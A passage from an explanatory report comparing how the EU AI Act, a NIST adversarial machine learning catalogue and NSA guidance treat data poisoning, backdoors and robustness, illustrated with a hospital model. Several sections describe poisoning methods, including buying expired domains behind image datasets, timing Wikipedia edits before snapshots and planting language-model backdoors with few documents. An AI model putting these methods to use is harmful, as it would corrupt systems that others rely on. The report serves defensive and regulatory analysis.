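The European Union's AI Act will require developers of certain AI systems to make them resilient to errors and to take suitable measures against data poisoning. Two American documents offer advice on poisoning but have no legal force. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for NIST, the US standards institute, catalogues attacks and defences. The US National Security Agency wrote *AI Data Security* (2025) with CISA (the US cybersecurity agency), the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

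| Text | Binding? | Intended for | Tests with noise or gaps | Protection of the data supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Providers of high-risk systems | Not named, but systems must be resilient to errors | Yes, where appropriate |
| NIST catalogue | No | People who design, deploy, evaluate or govern AI | No, it covers only attacks | Yes, briefly |
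| NSA guidance | No | Organisations that use AI, especially US agencies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure | Not specifically | Yes, in detail |

### Correct and complete data

A provider is, broadly, the company that puts an AI system on the market. The Act treats a system as high-risk if its use appears on a list that includes recruitment and biometric identification, or if it is part of certain products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

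Article 10 covers the data for training, validating and testing these systems. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 10*, requires data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the system's intended purpose. The Commission's original proposal required error-free and complete data without the qualification "to the best extent possible". The Commission's short summary of the article still omits that phrase, but the summary isn't legally binding. The standard also applies to labels, according to *Recital 67*, an explanatory passage from the Act's introduction reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

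Providers must also manage their data in ways that suit the system's purpose. This includes recording where the data came from, cleaning and labelling them, and stating what the data are supposed to measure. They must also identify any gaps that prevent compliance and work out how to address them. The article doesn't mention missingness mechanisms, but an assumption about why values are missing would fit among the assumptions that providers must state.

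Completeness and representativeness can conflict. In the earlier hospital example, a blank medication field was a sign of a brain injury. A developer who filled in every blank would remove this sign, and the records would no longer resemble those of new patients. Article 10 also requires providers to take account of the setting in which people will use the system. It is therefore best read as allowing a provider to leave informative gaps in the data if it documents them.

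Removing errors can also make data less representative. For example, a filter for unusual records might discard the records of every patient with a rare blood disorder, even though the hospital will use the model on such patients. Article 10 requires the data to have appropriate statistical properties for groups like this one, so a provider would have trouble defending the filter.

### Resilience to errors and attacks

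The European Commission's *Article 15* treats accidents and attacks separately. Its paragraph on accidents requires systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its surroundings. Providers may achieve this with backups or fail-safe plans. The hospital could keep a second instrument for measuring blood pressure, or have the software pass a case to a doctor when a vital reading is missing.

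Under the same paragraph, providers of systems that keep learning after release must reduce the risk of feedback loops as far as possible. For example, suppose the hospital scans only patients its model flags as at risk and records everyone else as "not injured". If it retrains the model on those records, the training data will include the injured patients the model missed, labelled as uninjured, and the next version will learn to miss similar injuries.

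The paragraph on attacks requires measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate the training data. It doesn't require a particular defence or a mathematical guarantee. It probably also covers an attacker who only hides values, because the wording isn't limited to false entries.

Article 15 of the Act uses the term "model poisoning" for tampering with pre-trained components that a provider uses in training. This would include a hidden backdoor in a language model on which a provider builds a high-risk system. Vassilev and colleagues use the term for direct changes to a trained model, and Fendley and colleagues use it for tampering with the training procedure. A contract that promises protection against "model poisoning" should therefore define the term.

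Developers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, have separate duties, which codes of practice cover in more detail. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) discusses these duties alongside Article 15. A company that supplies a model or tool for someone else's high-risk system must agree in writing to give that system's provider the information and technical access it needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. A provider that downloads free augmentation code would probably have to check for itself that the code doesn't plant a backdoor.

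### How providers could show resilience

Neither article requires providers to add noise or delete values in a test. A provider could hardly show that its system tolerates missing readings without testing it on incomplete data, but the Act doesn't specify the kind or amount of damage to test.

Researchers have proposed ways to check compliance. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) suggests that assessors ask whether the provider has tested the system under extreme loads and on unusual cases, monitors changes in its data, and has people try to attack the system. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) distinguishes resistance to attacks from resistance to natural changes such as noise, blur and worn sensors. An auditor using this distinction would want separate evidence for each, since a model that handles blurred images may still contain a backdoor.

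Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details. Providers that follow a standard the EU has officially recognised for this purpose are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. However, these standards are late. In its discussion of robustness standards, *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) cites an international document, ISO/IEC TR 24029-1:2021, which gives an overview of how to assess the robustness of neural networks. It is a technical report, so it provides information and sets no requirements.

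### What changed in 2026

The delay in the standards was one reason why the EU postponed the high-risk duties. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets two new starting dates:

- **2 December 2027** for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as recruitment.
- **2 August 2028** for systems that are high-risk because they belong to products under EU safety law.

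If the hospital's model is high-risk because it is a medical device, the second date applies. Systems on the market before the relevant date have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

According to *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. It hardly affects the data rules. It moves the permission to use sensitive personal data for detecting bias from Article 10 to a new article, and adjusts two other paragraphs to match. The requirement for correct and complete data and the wording of Article 15 are unchanged.

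Some AI systems also fall under an EU regulation on the cybersecurity of digital products. If they meet certain conditions in that regulation, the law now treats them as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, including the measures against poisoning. This shouldn't leave a gap in protection against poisoning, because another part of the Act's introduction, quoted in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), calls for risk assessments under the product regulation to consider it.

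The Commission must also decide by 2 August 2027 which products already have rules that protect people at least as well as the AI Act does. It may then limit how Articles 10 and 15 apply to those products. Makers of medical AI therefore can't yet be sure which parts of those articles they will have to follow.

### What defences cannot do, according to NIST

Vassilev and colleagues say poisoning attacks that make a model worse overall are usually easy to detect, because accuracy falls sharply, but targeted attacks are "notoriously challenging to defend against". They add that filters for backdoors work best when the attacker controls a large share of the data and are less effective against subtle attacks. Methods that reconstruct a backdoor's trigger generally assume a fixed pattern, so newer triggers that change with the input can defeat them.

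One kind of attack makes a model fail on a whole group, such as all women over 70 who take blood thinners. The attack needs poisoned records in proportion to the group's size, so small groups are the easiest to attack. Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof that any defence against such attacks has limits.

They also cite a result that a defender can't distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature of the data without making some assumption about the attack. In the hospital's records, an admission code that always appears with the label "not injured" might be a trigger, or it might belong to a clinic that treats only minor injuries. Someone who knows where the records came from might be able to tell which it is, but the records alone aren't enough.

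The catalogue includes several defences that rely on noise, including the label smoothing of Rosenfeld and colleagues and a method that combines random samples of the training data with noise in both training and testing. Vassilev and colleagues warn that differential privacy may lower accuracy, and say that developers have to weigh this for each application. They do not recommend an acceptable level of risk.

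### Securing the data supply

If developers can't reliably recognise poisoned data, they can try to keep attackers from tampering with the data in the first place. The NSA and its partners recommend using trusted sources, recording where every item came from, and having people digitally sign each change they make.

The guidance describes a cheap attack on large image datasets that consist of lists of links. If the owner of a linked website lets its address expire, an attacker can buy the address and replace the images. An attacker can often buy enough addresses to poison a dataset effectively for about $1,000, and $60 may be enough for one dataset, COYO-700M. As a defence, the people who compile the list can publish each original file's hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Developers then discard every download whose hash doesn't match. This check cannot detect poison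 that was already in the original file.

Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way because it publishes copies of its pages twice a month at known times. An attacker can edit a page just before it is copied, and volunteers may not notice until afterward. According to an analysis cited in the guidance, attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. The agencies suggest copying pages in random order, or freezing edits long enough for someone to review them.

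Text and images that developers collect from the open web have no curator to check them and no original hashes to compare them against. The agencies suggest, for instance, accepting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites, so that an attacker would have to control many of them. This also discards correct material that appears on only one site. The agencies advise organisations that lack the resources to check such data not to use it for now.

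### Weak points in the advice

Some of the other recommendations are less convincing. The agencies suggest adding clean data, for example through data augmentation, to "outnumber" the poisoned examples until the model "forgets" them. But a developer who doesn't know which records are poisoned will make altered copies of those too. If 100 of 10,000 records are poisoned and the developer adds nine copies of each record, 1,000 of the resulting 100,000 records are poisoned, which is still 1%. Augmentation helps only if the alterations weaken the poison, and in experiments by Turner and colleagues, flips and crops made one backdoor more effective.

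New clean data may not help much either. The agencies limit their advice to cases with few poisoned examples, but Souly and colleagues later planted a backdoor in language models with 250 poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text was in the training data.

The guidance also recommends combining several models because poison may affect only some of them. This works if each model trains on a separate part of the data, as in the voting defences with proven guarantees. If all the models train on the same poisoned data, they can all learn the same backdoor.

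The agencies advise that slow changes in a model's performance are more likely to come from natural changes in the data, and abrupt ones from poisoning. Yet one of their own examples of a natural change, a switch from miles to kilometres, would be abrupt. A backdoor might cause no visible change until someone uses the trigger.

### Corrupting data on purpose

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires correct and complete data. It doesn't mention data augmentation, such as hiding parts of images or blanking out columns of a table, but its wording leaves room for it. The duty applies "to the best extent possible" and depends on the system's purpose, and the article's list of data-preparation steps, such as cleaning and enrichment, is open-ended. A developer who keeps the correct records and alters only copies of them still has a correct dataset. Article 15 is a reason to train on altered copies,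 since a model trained with missing features may cope better when an instrument fails.

The same reasoning applies to tests. Article 10 allows a combination of datasets to meet the quality requirements, so a provider could measure accuracy on carefully checked records and resilience on damaged copies of the same records. Nobody can be sure that regulators will accept these interpretations, because the duties haven't started to apply.

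The American guidance explicitly allows for alterations. If developers permanently store an altered copy, such as a cropped or flipped image, the NSA and its partners advise them to save it as a new entry and document the change. An auditor can then distinguish the developers' deliberate changes from accidental errors and tampering. Developers can also use the record to tell medication fields they blanked on purpose from those that staff left empty.

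The legal case for altering data is weaker when the alteration makes a label false. Deleting the entry for a badly injured patient's alertness can do this. The defence of Rosenfeld and colleagues flips labels at random, so it deliberately creates errors. A provider could argue that the original labels are still correct and that the flips protect against poisoning. But Article 15 also requires the finished model to be accurate enough for its purpose, and the provider would have to show that it is. This may be difficult, because the flips can lower accuracy even without an attack.
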